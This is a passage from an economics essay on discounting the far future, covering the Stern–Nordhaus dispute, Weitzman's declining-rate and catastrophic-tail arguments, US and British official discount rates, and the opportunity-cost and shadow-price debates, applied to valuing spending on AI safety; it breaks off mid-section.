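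The economist Brad DeLong, in a reply quoted by Econlib, thought the 97.5 percent figure was misleading. Income in Dasgupta's model is much broader than reported GDP, and DeLong estimated that people would still consume an ordinary 77.5 percent of output. This seems a fair answer to the charge of absurdity. But DeLong agreed that the choice of η mattered most, and thought Stern should have tried values from 1 to 5.

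A higher η also has awkward consequences. Nordhaus defended his choice as aversion to inequality between generations. Beard and Kaczmarek recount that Stern and his colleague Taylor replied by applying an η of 3, which Nordhaus had used in one example, to people alive today. A dollar would then do 125 times as much good for someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources as for the rich person, so a transfer from the richer to the poorer would be worthwhile even if more than 99 percent of the money were lost on the way. This raises the question of whether Nordhaus supported redistribution on that scale. Weitzman found a similar tension in Stern's review, which showed great concern for the world's poor. That concern suggests a high η, but the review used a low one to justify transfers from the present to a much richer future.

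Beard and Kaczmarek think both sides used one parameter to represent too much. They would separate how quickly extra consumption stops improving people's lives, which researchers can measure, from the moral question of how much inequality matters.

Dasgupta did not claim that a higher η would make the case for cutting emissions weaker. It could make it stronger, depending on whether the danger of a very bad outcome outweighs expected growth. Suppose consumption per person will certainly be seven times as high in a century. Then suppose instead that there is a 5 percent chance of its falling to a fifth of today's level. With δ at zero, the present value of one dollar delivered in a hundred years, whatever happens, is:

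| η | Sevenfold growth is certain | 5% chance of a fall to one-fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 cents | 39 cents |
| 2 | 2 cents | $1.27 |
| 3 | 0.3 cents | $6.25 |

Raising η from 1 to 3 makes the later dollar almost worthless if growth is certain, but multiplies its value by 16 if there is a small chance of collapse, because nearly all its value then comes from the case in which people are desperately poor.

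### Weitzman on catastrophic tails

Weitzman based his view of the dispute on this second kind of case. He thought the main purpose of climate policy might be insurance against ruin, whereas economists had been treating it as a way to smooth consumption between a poorer present and a richer future. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expected about 2.8°C of further warming over a century. Weitzman used its figures to estimate the chance of more than 4.5°C at about 15 percent and of more than 6°C at very roughly 3 percent. The world has not been that hot for tens of millions of years, so economists have no data on what an economy would be like at those temperatures.

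If planners knew the average growth rate and how much growth varies, and growth followed a bell curve, terrible outcomes would be so rare that they would barely affect the value of a later dollar. But nobody knows those two numbers for a hotter world, so planners have to estimate them from limited evidence. Allowing for errors in the estimates gives the distribution "thick tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are more likely than the bell curve implies. As outcomes get worse, the value of a dollar to the people living through them then rises faster than the probability of those outcomes falls. As a result, a guaranteed dollar of future consumption has an infinite expected value, whatever the rate of pure time preference.

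The infinity is not a guide to policy, because no society could act on it without giving up almost everything for a tiny amount of protection. It also depends on the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. Weitzman accepted that the importance of the effect has to be judged case by case. The more modest lesson is that a model covering only the middle of the range can leave out most of what matters, and changing the discount rate cannot correct that omission.

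Weitzman recommended much less drastic action than Stern did. He wanted the world to start cutting emissions gradually, spend serious money on detecting early signs of runaway warming, and openly debate emergency measures, such as reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere. If the signs turned bad in ten or twenty years, the world could still decide on drastic cuts. Dietz and Stern thought that waiting for uncertainty to shrink was exactly the wrong strategy. Weitzman's approach depends largely on a warning coming early enough to be useful, and he conceded that it might not.

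AI safety spending has more in common with this insurance than with a gradual programme of emission cuts. The comparison is imperfect, because Weitzman's argument values protection for survivors of a climate disaster, who would be so poor that each dollar would be worth a great deal to them, whereas extinction would leave no survivors. But in both cases we need to estimate the chance of the worst outcome and how much the spending reduces it. The prospect of early warning also matters in both, since a government that could count on seeing the danger in time would have a better case for holding back some of its money.

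### What they disagreed about, and whether it narrowed

Some of the dispute was about facts, including the growth forecast. Stern put the damage from unchecked warming at about 5 percent of GDP, while most estimates for a century ahead lay between 0 and 3 percent. Weitzman thought the estimated cost of cutting emissions might be too low by half or more. Tol and Yohe (2006) accused the Stern Review of counting risk twice and of assuming that people would stay equally vulnerable to the climate for two centuries or longer. They called this substandard analysis, but considered the low discount rate only debatable.

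Figures that Nordhaus gave Dasgupta help to show how much the facts mattered. Putting Stern's δ into DICE, with η already at 1, raised the carbon price more than elevenfold, from $13 to $150. All the other differences between the models roughly doubled it, to $310. Dasgupta concluded that Stern's call for strong action came mainly from views about fairness between generations, and much less from new climate science. But combining Stern's δ with a more alarming worst case in DICE raised the price to $400, which suggests that the severity of the worst case could matter more than all the other factual disagreements combined.

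Apart from the allowance for extinction, the choice of δ was an ethical question. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, thought Stern had treated it one-sidedly by ignoring the view, which they trace to David Hume, that people may care more about those closer to them. Whether market behaviour should count at all in answering such questions is also partly an ethical question, so better data on interest rates could not settle it.

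Stern's team felt that critics had focused on the wrong part of their work. In their final reply, *Right for the Right Reasons* (2007), they said that formal modelling of climate damage was a small part of the evidence and, on its own, a poor tool for deciding such a long-term and uncertain question. They were answering Weitzman's suggestion that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons.

Views on the rate itself converged somewhat. Weitzman argued in 2007 that uncertainty about the correct rate pointed to roughly 2 to 4 percent for benefits a century away, and the typical answer in later surveys of specialists also lies between Stern's rate and Nordhaus's.

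Views on the principles changed less. In *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change Paper 2*, Stern (2014) still argued that economists had made serious errors about discounting because they underestimated the possible damage and trusted flawed market information. CORE Econ expects the ethical disagreement to continue.

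## Uncertain rates, declining schedules and what governments use

Stern and Nordhaus each chose one discount rate and applied it to every year. Someone who finds both partly convincing would misvalue distant benefits by averaging the two rates, and the error grows the longer the benefits take to arrive.

### Averaging present values

Suppose the right discount rate for the next few centuries is either 1 percent or 7 percent a year, with even odds, and a government has to decide on a project before it learns which. A benefit of $1 million in a hundred years has a present value of about $368,000 at 1 percent and about $900 at 7 percent. The average of those two values is about $184,000, ten times the present value of about $18,000 at the average rate of 4 percent.

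Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued that planners should average discount factors, meaning the present value of a later dollar in each scenario. They can then work out which single rate would give the same result. If the rate is r_i with probability p_i, the effective rate R for a wait of t years solves

e^(−Rt) = Σ p_i · e^(−r_i t)

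With even odds of 1 and 7 percent, a benefit of $1 million is worth:

| Years until the benefit | If the rate is 1% | If it is 7% | Average | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $905,000 | $497,000 | $701,000 | 3.6% |
| 50 | $607,000 | $30,000 | $318,000 | 2.3% |
| 100 | $368,000 | $900 | $184,000 | 1.7% |
| 200 | $135,000 | less than $1 | $68,000 | 1.3% |

The effective rate starts at 4 percent and falls towards 1 percent, the lowest rate that might be right, because discounting compounds. Discounted over a century at 7 percent, the benefit is worth almost nothing today, so nearly all the expected value comes from the 1 percent scenario.

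Weitzman thought this matched how people feel about the far future. At a constant 4 percent, a catastrophe in 400 years matters only about 1/55 as much as the same catastrophe in 300 years, but hardly anyone feels the extra century makes that much difference. If the rate could be either 1 or 7 percent, the later catastrophe matters about 1/2.7 as much.

The argument depends on the uncertainty being lasting. If returns fluctuated around a known average, good and bad decades would mostly cancel out and the effective rate would stay close to that average. Weitzman argued that nobody knows the long-run average. People a century ago could not have imagined computers, and people a century from now may have technology that is just as hard to imagine today, or they may be crowded, polluted and disappointed by slow progress. Returns on capital would be very different in those two futures.

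His proof concerns the limit as the wait becomes infinitely long. Over shorter periods, the odds still matter a great deal. If the chance of the 1 percent rate is only 5 percent, the effective rate over a century is 3.9 percent instead of 1.7. The lowest rate considered also matters. If there is a 5 percent chance that the right rate is zero forever, $1 million is worth at least $50,000 today, no matter how late it comes.

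For AI safety spending, the effect of an uncertain discount rate depends on whose benefits count. Consider again a catastrophe ten years away, and suppose that avoiding it brings $1 million in every later year. At 4 percent, the first thirty years of benefits are worth $11.7 million and the endless stream is worth $16.8 million. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent, these figures rise to $14.8 million and $48.8 million. Uncertainty about the rate adds about a quarter to the benefits for people alive today, and nearly triples the total when all later generations are included.

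Weitzman assumed, though, that a project's benefits were unrelated to which rate turned out to be right, and safety spending may not meet that condition. Safety work produces its benefits in futures where AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous, and returns on capital may well be high in those futures too. If all the benefits came in the 7 percent scenario, 7 percent would be the rate to use.

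### Gollier's opposite answer

The economist Christian Gollier reached the opposite conclusion by moving the money forwards in time instead of backwards. If the government invests a dollar at the market rate instead of spending it on the project, the dollar will grow in a century to $2.72 at 1 percent or $1,097 at 7 percent. The average is $550, so it seems that the project should have to return $550 per dollar, or 6.3 percent a year, whereas Weitzman's method requires only $5.42. The effective rate under Gollier's method is 4.4 percent over ten years and rises towards 7 percent over longer periods.

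Both methods look reasonable, but they cannot both be right. Gollier and Weitzman (2009), in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain*, resolved the conflict by measuring welfare instead of dollars. People will be much richer in a century if capital earns 7 percent than if it earns 1 percent, so an extra dollar will do them less good.

If η is 1, for example, and people save sensibly, their consumption in a century will be about 403 times as high in the 7 percent future as in the 1 percent future. An extra dollar in the 7 percent future then does 1/403 as much good, so $1,097 there adds as much welfare as $2.72 in the 1 percent future. Gollier's $550 came from averaging the two sums as if a dollar did equal good in both futures. With that corrected, the project has to return $5.42, the same as under Weitzman's method.

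When η is 1, the match with Weitzman's original formula is exact because people consume the same amount today whichever rate they expect. For other values of η, the probabilities need adjusting for risk, but the two methods still agree with each other and the effective rate still falls towards its lowest possible value. Gollier and Weitzman link the decline to precautionary saving, because lasting uncertainty about growth makes the distant future riskier than the near future and prudent people save more for it. Their model covers small, safe projects and assumes that the return never changes once it is known.

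### Why a falling rate need not lead to broken plans

A declining discount rate can make a government abandon its own plans without having learned anything new. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Suppose a government always discounts the next fifty years at 5 percent and everything after that at 1 percent, purely as a matter of preference. It is considering a project that would cost $1 million in 2076 and pay $3 million in 2126. In 2026 both dates are at least fifty years off, so the government compares them at 1 percent. The payoff needs to be at least $1.65 million, so the government approves the project. In 2076 the same fifty years are the near future, and the government discounts them at 5 percent. The payoff now needs to be at least $12.2 million, so the government cancels the project, even though it has learned nothing relevant since 2026.

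Suppose instead that the government is unsure whether the rate is 1 or 7 percent and will find out before 2076. In 2026 the plan has an expected present value of about $235,000. If the rate turns out to be 7 percent, the payoff would need to be $33 million for the plan to be worth continuing, so the government will cancel it, and the government of 2026 would agree with that decision. If the government allows for this cancellation in advance, the plan's expected present value rises to $249,000. The schedule declines in both examples, but here the government changes its mind only because it has learned the rate.

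Real governments learn slowly, and they can bring the inconsistency back by applying a fixed table of rates. In 2003 the Green Book, the British Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, set a rate of 3.5 percent for the first thirty years after an appraisal, falling in steps to 1 percent after three hundred years. An official using that table in 2003 would have discounted the year 2080 at 2.5 percent, but one using it in 2053 would apply 3.5 percent, even if nobody had learned anything about returns in between. To avoid this, a treasury has to revise its table as evidence comes in.

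### What the experts recommend

Weitzman later replaced the hypothetical odds with real opinions. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, used answers from 2,160 economists about the right rate. They ranged from −3 to 27 percent, with a mean of about 4. He treated the spread of answers as a probability distribution, which made the effective rate decline steeply even if each economist believed in a constant one. The name comes from the gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve that roughly fits the answers. If their mean is μ and their standard deviation σ, the rate that applies in year t is

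R(t) = μ / (1 + tσ²/μ)

so wider disagreement makes the rate fall faster.

Averaging is less clearly sensible when the uncertainty comes from disagreement between economists. Those with high rates give the distant future almost no weight, so at longer horizons the average increasingly reflects the views of those with low rates. In the very long run, according to *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025), "a dictatorship of the patient takes hold". That is reasonable if the economists are forecasting returns, since events will eventually show who was right. But part of their disagreement is about pure time preference, and no future interest rate will settle that. Averaging moral views is a way to share power between people who disagree. The defence against time inconsistency also fails for moral disagreement, because it relied on the government learning the true rate.

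In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked specialists about each part of the discount rate separately, for a global public project with effects over more than a hundred years. They identified 627 people who had published on the subject in leading economics journals since 2000, and contacted them in 2014. Of these, 185 gave numbers and another 12 gave only comments.

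| | Mean | Median | Most common answer | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 0 to 8% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility (η) | 1.35 | 1 | 1 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth in consumption per person (g) | 1.7% | 1.6% | 2% | −2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.4% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 6% |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% | 2% | 0 to 10% |

The experts disagreed most visibly about the rate of pure time preference (δ). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero, but only 38 percent of the respondents chose 0.1 percent or less. They agreed more about which overall discount rates were acceptable, with more than three-quarters comfortable with 2 percent and 92 percent comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3 percent.

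Most of the experts did not derive their recommended rate from the simple Ramsey rule. When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own δ, η and growth forecast into r = δ + ηg, the mean was 3.5 percent, 1.2 percentage points above the mean recommendation. The experts' comments suggest some reasons. Those who raised uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others, and those who mentioned environmental scarcity about 1 point lower. The statistical analysis also implies that an expert who relied entirely on ethics would recommend a rate 2 points below one who relied entirely on market forecasts. Four-fifths of the experts thought both should count.

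Applying Weitzman's formula to these answers gives a rate that falls from 2.3 percent to 1.4 percent after fifty years and 1.1 percent after a hundred. This probably overstates the decline, because the survey asked for a single long-term figure and some experts had already lowered theirs to allow for uncertainty.

The survey is a limited guide to AI safety spending. About 70 percent of those contacted gave no numbers, although Drupp and colleagues found no sign that this biased the recommended rate. No respondent forecast growth above 5 percent a year, which transformative AI could exceed. The 2 percent figure is also a risk-free rate, so analysts must first convert uncertain benefits into the certain amount they consider equally good, which is the hard part for safety spending.

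Philosophers seem to accept a similar rate. EDGI, a network of researchers who monitor US environmental agencies, reports in *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* that experts in both economics and philosophy widely back 2 percent. The Ramsey rule gives exactly that rate when δ is zero, η is 1 and growth is 2 percent.

### Official rates at the end of 2026

The United States adopted the 2 percent rate in 2023 and dropped it in 2025. Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is the federal guidance on how agencies should weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. The 2003 version called for results at both 3 percent and 7 percent. For the 2023 revision, OMB's *Default Social Rate of Time Preference Estimates* (2023) derived the 2 percent default from yields on Treasury securities. Pizer and Prest (2025) attribute the change to lower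 market interest rates and two decades of research. The revision also removed the 7 percent rate, which was based on returns to capital. Agencies would instead adjust a project's costs and benefits for any private investment it displaced or encouraged, and discount everything at 2 percent.

Weitzman's argument also influenced the revision. Britain and France already used declining schedules when Freeman, Groom and Pizer considered in 2014 whether the United States should follow. The schedule from OMB (2023) kept the rate at 2 percent until 2079 and then lowered it in steps to 1.1 percent for 2164 to 2172. It attached rates to calendar years, so the rate for 2100 would not have changed just because time passed. OIRA, the part of OMB that reviews regulations, gave uncertainty about long-run rates as the reason for the decline. OMB planned to update the estimates every three years, beginning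 in 2026.

That update could not happen on those terms because on 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (Federal Register, 2025), that told OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and bring back the 2003 one. In April, Vought's *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025) restored the 1992 version of a companion guide on federal programmes. EDGI reports a legal objection to replacing the 2023 circular, based on a law that sets requirements for OMB's guidance on costs and benefits. Cordes, one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, backed the case for revision with some reservations in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026).

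The government is therefore back to 3 and 7 percent for regulations. OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March, but only for narrower tasks such as deciding whether to lease or buy a building. These rates do not apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

In climate policy, changes in the discount rate can greatly affect the social cost of carbon, an official estimate of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, notes that the estimate was $7 or less in Trump's first term and $190 under President Biden, and attributes much of the difference to discount rates. Pizer and Prest found that lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2 percent can alone more than double the estimate.

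Britain has moved in the other direction, and its new headline rate of 3 percent equals the lower of the two American ones.

A US agency proposing a major rule on AI safety would have to show its results at discount rates of both 3 and 7 percent. The table gives the present value of $1 billion of avoided damage at those rates and at the abandoned 2 percent rate.

| Years until the damage | At 2% | At 3% | At 7% |
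|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $820 million | $744 million | $508 million |
| 100 | $138 million | $52 million | $1.2 million |

The return to 3 percent lowers the value of preventing damage ten years from now by only 9 percent. A rule meant to prevent a catastrophe in the 2030s could easily pass a cost-benefit test at any of these rates, if analysts accepted the risk estimates behind it and counted the deaths it would prevent.

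The 2025 order adds an obstacle that no discount rate can remove. Unless a new rule is exempt, as rules on national security are, agencies must identify at least ten existing regulations to repeal and offset the new rule's costs with savings from repeals. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* explains that agencies discount these costs and savings at 7 percent over an infinite horizon. A rule that costs $200 million a year therefore counts as a $2.9 billion burden, regardless of how much damage it prevents.

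## When the return on the best alternative is the right rate

US agencies have to show results at a 7 percent discount rate because private capital earns roughly that much. Someone can defend this rate without believing that later people matter less. The money for a public project could have gone into a private investment, and if that investment would leave later people better off, it seems perverse to give them the project instead.

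Suppose a government has $1 million to spend on people who will be alive in 30 years. Invested at 5 percent a year, the money would grow to $4.3 million. If the government instead spent it on a flood barrier that prevented $3 million of damage in 30 years, those people would be $1.3 million worse off than if they had received the invested money. Discounted at 5 percent, the barrier's benefit is worth $694,000 today, which is less than its $1 million cost. The discount rate here only compares two gifts to the same people, so it applies even if their welfare counts in full, and caring more about them is a stronger reason to choose the larger gift.

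### Hanson's disaster deflector

Hanson (2008), in *For Discount Rates*, defended this view against Yudkowsky with a story that is initially about place rather than time. A billionaire builds a machine to deflect asteroids. It cannot protect everywhere perfectly, and the billionaire, wanting to be fair, protects every place on Earth equally. The billionaire also publishes what it would cost to protect each place a little more, and what it would save to protect it a little less.

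People in rich, crowded places towards the poles offer to pay more than the published cost for extra protection. The billionaire accepts, since they gain and the profit can help others. People in poor and nearly empty places near the equator then ask for less protection and a share of the savings, because they would rather have the cash, and the billionaire agrees again. Protection ends up very unequal, although the billionaire never cared more about one place than another.

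Hanson then replaced places with times, so that the machine protects future periods from disasters such as global warming or "rampaging robots". Future people cannot make offers, but the billionaire can guess what they would want and send them money by investing it. If the people of some period would rather have the invested money than a bit more protection, the billionaire should protect them less and invest for them. Otherwise, the billionaire should persuade others who are already investing for that period to pay for the extra protection.

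Suppose an extra unit of protection costs $1 million now, whichever period it covers, and the people it protects would value it at $50 million. The billionaire should buy it for people in 2056, because the same money invested at 5 percent would give them only $4.3 million. Investing would give people in 2126 about $131 million, so for them the billionaire should invest instead. An ordinary 5 percent discount rate would produce the same plan.

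Yudkowsky could accept most of this. At the start of *Against Discount Rates*, he exempted discounting for the opportunity cost of other investments and for the chance of catastrophes that destroy resources or consumers. He objected to a discount rate in people's "pure preferences", and Hanson's story does not need one. Both could say that a person in 2126 matters as much as a person today and that money should go where it does that person the most good.

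They disagreed about what people's behaviour shows. Hanson pointed out that investing makes it very cheap to help people in the distant future. At 2 percent a year, $1 grows over 12,000 years to about a googol dollars (1 followed by 100 zeros), even after allowing for only a one-in-a-thousand chance that anyone will be there to receive it. Since hardly anyone is eager to invest on these terms, he concluded that hardly anyone cares about the far future at all. He asked how people could then have a moral duty to care about it almost as much as the present. He suspected that people who back policies for the far future want to control it more than to enrich it.

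This is the weakest part of his argument. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so no economy will pay out a googol dollars in real goods, and a sensible investor would not expect a 2 percent return to last. People may also hold back because they doubt the money would arrive. Hanson noted that many kinds of terms in wills are legally unenforceable and that charities must spend part of their capital each year. He thought that removing these barriers might be the best way to help the far future, and that few people try because they don't care. Even if people are indifferent to the far future, it doesn't follow that they should be.

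Hanson also discounted disasters at market returns, like anything else, but Yudkowsky ended his post by rejecting a 5 percent rate, compounded over a century, for global catastrophic risks. Who is right depends on whether the argument for investing the money instead still holds when the loss is a catastrophe.

### What the argument requires

A gift of invested money is a real alternative to a project only if several things are true:

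- Someone actually invests the money and keeps reinvesting the returns.
- The proceeds reach the people who bear the loss.
- Money can make up for what those people lose.
- The project is small compared with the economy.
- The project and the investment carry similar risks.

Governments that turn down a flood barrier usually leave the money with taxpayers or spend it on something else. They rarely put it in a fund for the people of 2056. If taxpayers keep the $1 million and save a fifth of it, the savings grow to $864,000 in 30 years, and the barrier would benefit later people far more. Reinvestment matters even more over longer periods. If the owners of a fund spend half its 5 percent return each year, $1 million grows to $12 million in a century, compared with $131 million if they reinvest the full return.

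The proceeds can also go to the wrong people. Brennan's article in *Resources* mentions that Dutch explorers bought Manhattan in 1626 for $24. At just over 6 percent a year, that sum would have grown to more than $40 billion by 1990, about as much as all of Manhattan earned that year. But no such fund existed in 1990 for the descendants of the people who had lived there.

Derek Parfit thought this gap between possible and actual compensation was crucial. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he considered a policy that might cause genetic deformities. Suppose $1 million would compensate each affected child. At 5 percent, a government would have to set aside $952,000 today for a child born next year, but only $377,000 for one born in twenty years. This gives it a reason to worry less now about the later deformity. The reason disappears if the government is not going to pay, perhaps because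 nobody will be able to tell which deformities the policy caused. An official who had already built the reason into a discount rate might not notice that it no longer applied.

Parfit also described an airport that would destroy a stretch of beautiful countryside. Money received next year is worth more than the same amount in twenty years because the owner can reinvest it. Nobody can reinvest the pleasure of a walk there, so opportunity cost gives no reason to count next year's walks for more than later ones. Broughel (2018) similarly complains in *The Unsettled Matter of Discounting the Future* that official practice treats all benefits as if they were cash.

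Growth can make irreplaceable things more valuable. Summers and Zeckhauser (2008), in *Policymaking for posterity*, concluded that there may be more reason to protect natural amenities if later generations are richer. Suppose a forest gives people $1 million of enjoyment this year, and the amount they would pay for it rises by 3 percent a year as they grow richer. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the enjoyment it gives 100 years from now has a present value of $146,000. If an analyst ignored the rise in value, the figure would be $7,600.

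A project's size matters because a market return is the price of a little more money later in an economy that is otherwise on course. Cowen (2007) observes in *Caring about the Distant Future* that economists who appeal to opportunity cost usually have in mind something like a dam or a new bus line. Hanson also acknowledged that a gift large enough to make a whole period much richer could change market returns. If a project determines whether there will be an economy in 2056, today's return on shares is a poor guide to the project's value.

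Comparing average returns can hide differences in risk. The flood barrier in the opening example returns 3.7 percent a year. If its benefit is certain and the 5 percent is what shares earn on average, the two gifts carry different risks. A safe investment at 2 percent would give people only $1.8 million after 30 years, and many of them might prefer a certain $3 million to a gamble that averages $4.3 million. A project that pays off mainly in bad times should be discounted at an even lower rate than a safe one, for the same reason people buy insurance even though it loses them money on average.

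### Counting the cost directly

Parfit concluded that planners should enter opportunity costs in the accounts as costs, a position he and Cowen defended again in 1992. If the flood barrier deprives the people of 2056 of $4.3 million, the planner should list that amount as a loss in 2056. If taxpayers would have saved only a fifth of the money, the loss is $864,000. This method gives the same answer as a 5 percent discount rate when the investment argument works, and lets the planner see which assumption has failed when it doesn't. A discount rate would reduce the weight of every later benefit, including walks in the country and people's lives, whether or not anyone had invested anything.

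Many economists came to a similar view for their own reasons. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, traces the change to work by Martin Feldstein and Kenneth Arrow in the 1960s. Arrow pointed out that a project which displaces private investment this year also displaces the later consumption and investment that the returns would have paid for. Those losses should be counted among the project's costs, and the discount rate is then needed only to compare consumption at different dates.

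Robinson found it paradoxical that philosophers were accepting discounting because of an economic argument that economists were abandoning, while economists defended it by appealing to people's preferences, an argument philosophers found unconvincing. He counted Parfit among the philosophers reluctant to contest the opportunity cost argument, which seems unfair because Parfit's examples of the airport and the deformities do contest it.

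### The shadow price of capital

To count displaced investment as a cost, an analyst needs to know what it is worth to consumers. A dollar of investment would be worth a dollar of consumption if savers received everything that capital earns, but taxes take part of it. Resources for the Future's *Discounting for Public Benefit-Cost Analysis* works through the simplest case, using the two official American rates. A dollar of capital earns 7 cents a year forever, of which the saver gets 3 cents and the government gets 4. Savers accept 3 cents a year, so consumers' discount rate is 3 percent. If the government spends its 4 cents on things people value, society gets the full 7 cents each year. Discounted at 3 percent, those returns are worth 7/3 of a dollar, or $2.33.

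That $2.33 is the shadow price of capital, meaning the value to consumers of a dollar of investment. Under the method Stephen Marglin and David Bradford developed in the 1960s and 1970s, the analyst multiplies any cost that displaces investment by the shadow price, then discounts everything at the consumption rate. Robert Lind, who helped establish the approach, reported estimates of that rate between 1 and 5 percent.

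Resources for the Future's *The Shadow Price of Capital* gives an example in which the choice of method reverses the decision. A rule costs $1 today, all of it taken from investment, and brings consumers $10 in 40 years.

| | Shadow price, then 3% | Everything at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.33 | $1.00 |
| Present value of $10 in 40 years | $3.07 | $0.67 |
| Net benefit | +$0.73 | −$0.33 |

The two methods make different assumptions about what people would have done with the returns. Discounting at 7 percent assumes that they would have reinvested every cent for 40 years, turning the $1 into $15, which is more than $10. The shadow price of $2.33 assumes that they would have spent the 7 cents each year. Hanson's argument assumes that the investor never withdraws from the fund, so the shadow price method changes that assumption more than it refutes the argument.

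If the project also paid a constant sum every year forever, the two methods would agree about whether to go ahead. A rule that costs $1 of permanent capital passes either test only if it brings consumers more than 7 cents a year. The 7 percent rate is right for such projects, but not for those whose benefits come at different times from the returns on the investment they displace.

Permanent capital is itself an extreme assumption. Machines wear out, and their owners replace them out of what they earn. Li and Pizer (2018), in *The Discount Rate for Public Policy over the Distant Future*, allow for this with the formula

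v = (1 − s)(i + μ) / (c + μ − s(i + μ))

where v is the shadow price, i the return on investment, c the consumption rate, μ the yearly rate at which capital wears out and s the share of gross returns that people reinvest. With i at 7 percent, c at 3 percent, μ at 10 percent and s at 30 percent, v is about 1.5, which is also Li and Pizer's preferred value. If people reinvest just enough to keep the capital going for ever, v rises to 2.33, and Li and Pizer treat this as the upper limit. Later work by Pizer suggests about 1.2, because part of the 7 percent return is a reward for risk and has nothing to do with tax.

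Multiplying costs by 1.2 makes a modest correction. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that its 2015 plan to limit emissions from power stations would cost $8.4 billion in 2030 and bring net benefits of $26 billion to $46 billion. If every dollar of that cost displaced investment, the adjusted cost would be $10.1 billion and the net benefits would fall to between $24 billion and $44 billion.

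Some economists still prefer a high rate. A group including Burgess and Zerbe recommended 6 to 8 percent for public projects on grounds of opportunity cost, and Moore, Boardman and Vining (2013) replied to them in *More appropriate discounting*. An older compromise, associated with Arnold Harberger, takes a weighted average of the rates for investment and consumption. If those rates are 7 and 3 percent, a project that draws half its money from each source would use 5 percent. Li and Pizer show that the average is correct if the economy lasts only two periods or the benefits are constant and perpetual, but not in general.

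### Why the gap shrinks over long horizons

Displacing investment multiplies a project's cost once, by at most 2.33. Raising the discount rate from 3 to 7 percent reduces the present value of a benefit more with each year of delay, and divides it by 45 if the benefit is a century away. So a 7 percent rate greatly overcorrects for displaced investment when the benefits are far in the future.

Li and Pizer turn this into a formula for the single rate that gives the right answer for a benefit t years away:

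ρ = (1 + c) · k^(1/t) − 1

Here k is the value to consumers of a dollar of the project's costs divided by the value of a dollar of its benefits. If all the costs displace investment and people consume all the benefits, k equals the shadow price. If consumers bear all the costs and all the benefits add to investment, k is 1 divided by the shadow price. These two cases set the highest and lowest rates that could be right. With a consumption rate of 3 percent, they are:

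| Years until the benefit | Shadow price of 1.5 | Shadow price of 2.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.1% to 7.3% | −5.4% to 12.1% |
| 30 | 1.6% to 4.4% | 0.1% to 6.0% |
| 50 | 2.2% to 3.8% | 1.3% to 4.8% |
| 100 | 2.6% to 3.4% | 2.1% to 3.9% |

The further away the benefit, the closer the rate must be to 3 percent. The damage from carbon emissions is spread over a very long period, and Li and Pizer put the right rate for it between 2.6 and 3.4 percent if the shadow price is 1.5. Estimates of the damage across that range differ by a factor of two, compared with at least six when analysts use 3 and 7 percent.

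The result is much less helpful over ten years. With a shadow price of 1.5, a rate of 7 percent is about right for a project that takes all its money from investment and returns all its benefits as consumption. A safety programme meant to avert a disaster in the 2030s might meet the first condition, since much of the money could otherwise have gone into data centres or factories. But its benefits would not all be consumption, because averting the disaster would also preserve capital, which counts as a gain in investment and lowers the rate. Li and Pizer also leave risk out of their model, so their formula cannot allow for a project whose benefits come mainly when other investments fail.

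### People who are missing from the market

Market returns depend on the choices of people who can trade, which in 2026 excludes anyone born in 2060. If later generations could trade too, they would presumably pay present people to consume less and leave them more, which would lower interest rates. The market rate therefore seems too high for discounting benefits to later generations.

Caplin and Leahy (2023) point out a weakness in this argument in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*. Many households are also missing from the market because they would like to borrow against their future wages but cannot. If they could, their borrowing would push interest rates up. A government that had to spread a project's costs and benefits over everyone would need to weigh the two missing groups against each other.

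A government that gives later generations more weight than market interest rates imply may still have a better way to help them than funding low-return projects. Suppose it could take $1 million from today's young workers and put it into a project that returns 2 percent a year, giving $1.8 million to the young people of 2056. It could instead let the workers invest the money at 5 percent. They would have $4.3 million by 2056, and the government could then tax them $1.8 million to give the young the same amount, leaving the workers, by then old, with $2.5 million. To help more distant generations, the government can repeat the transfer from each old generation to the next young one.

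This reply is strong in theory, but it assumes that the workers actually invest and that successive governments carry out a plan whose first beneficiaries are not yet born. Caplin and Leahy set political feasibility aside, which is a large omission for a plan that spans a century. They also assume a small project whose payoff is certain.

They think one argument for a rate below the market's survives. A person of 70 may wish they had saved more at 30, because people discount their own past much as they discount their future. In 2056, no tax can move money from someone's younger self to their older self, since only the older self exists then. A government that gives weight to the older self's view will accept lower returns than the market does, which leaves the younger self somewhat worse off. When Caplin and Leahy first made this case in 2000, Hanson called it more plausible than he would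 have thought possible, in *Market failure to sufficently weigh the future*. He added that, according to Caplin and Leahy's paper, governments seem to give the future even less weight than private people do.

### When nobody is left to compensate

Some harms from AI would resemble the flood. If a faulty trading system costs pension funds $3 million in 2056, $4.3 million from an investment could more than make up for it, provided that someone has set the money aside and pays it to those funds. The market return, corrected for tax and risk, is a fair test of spending to prevent such losses.

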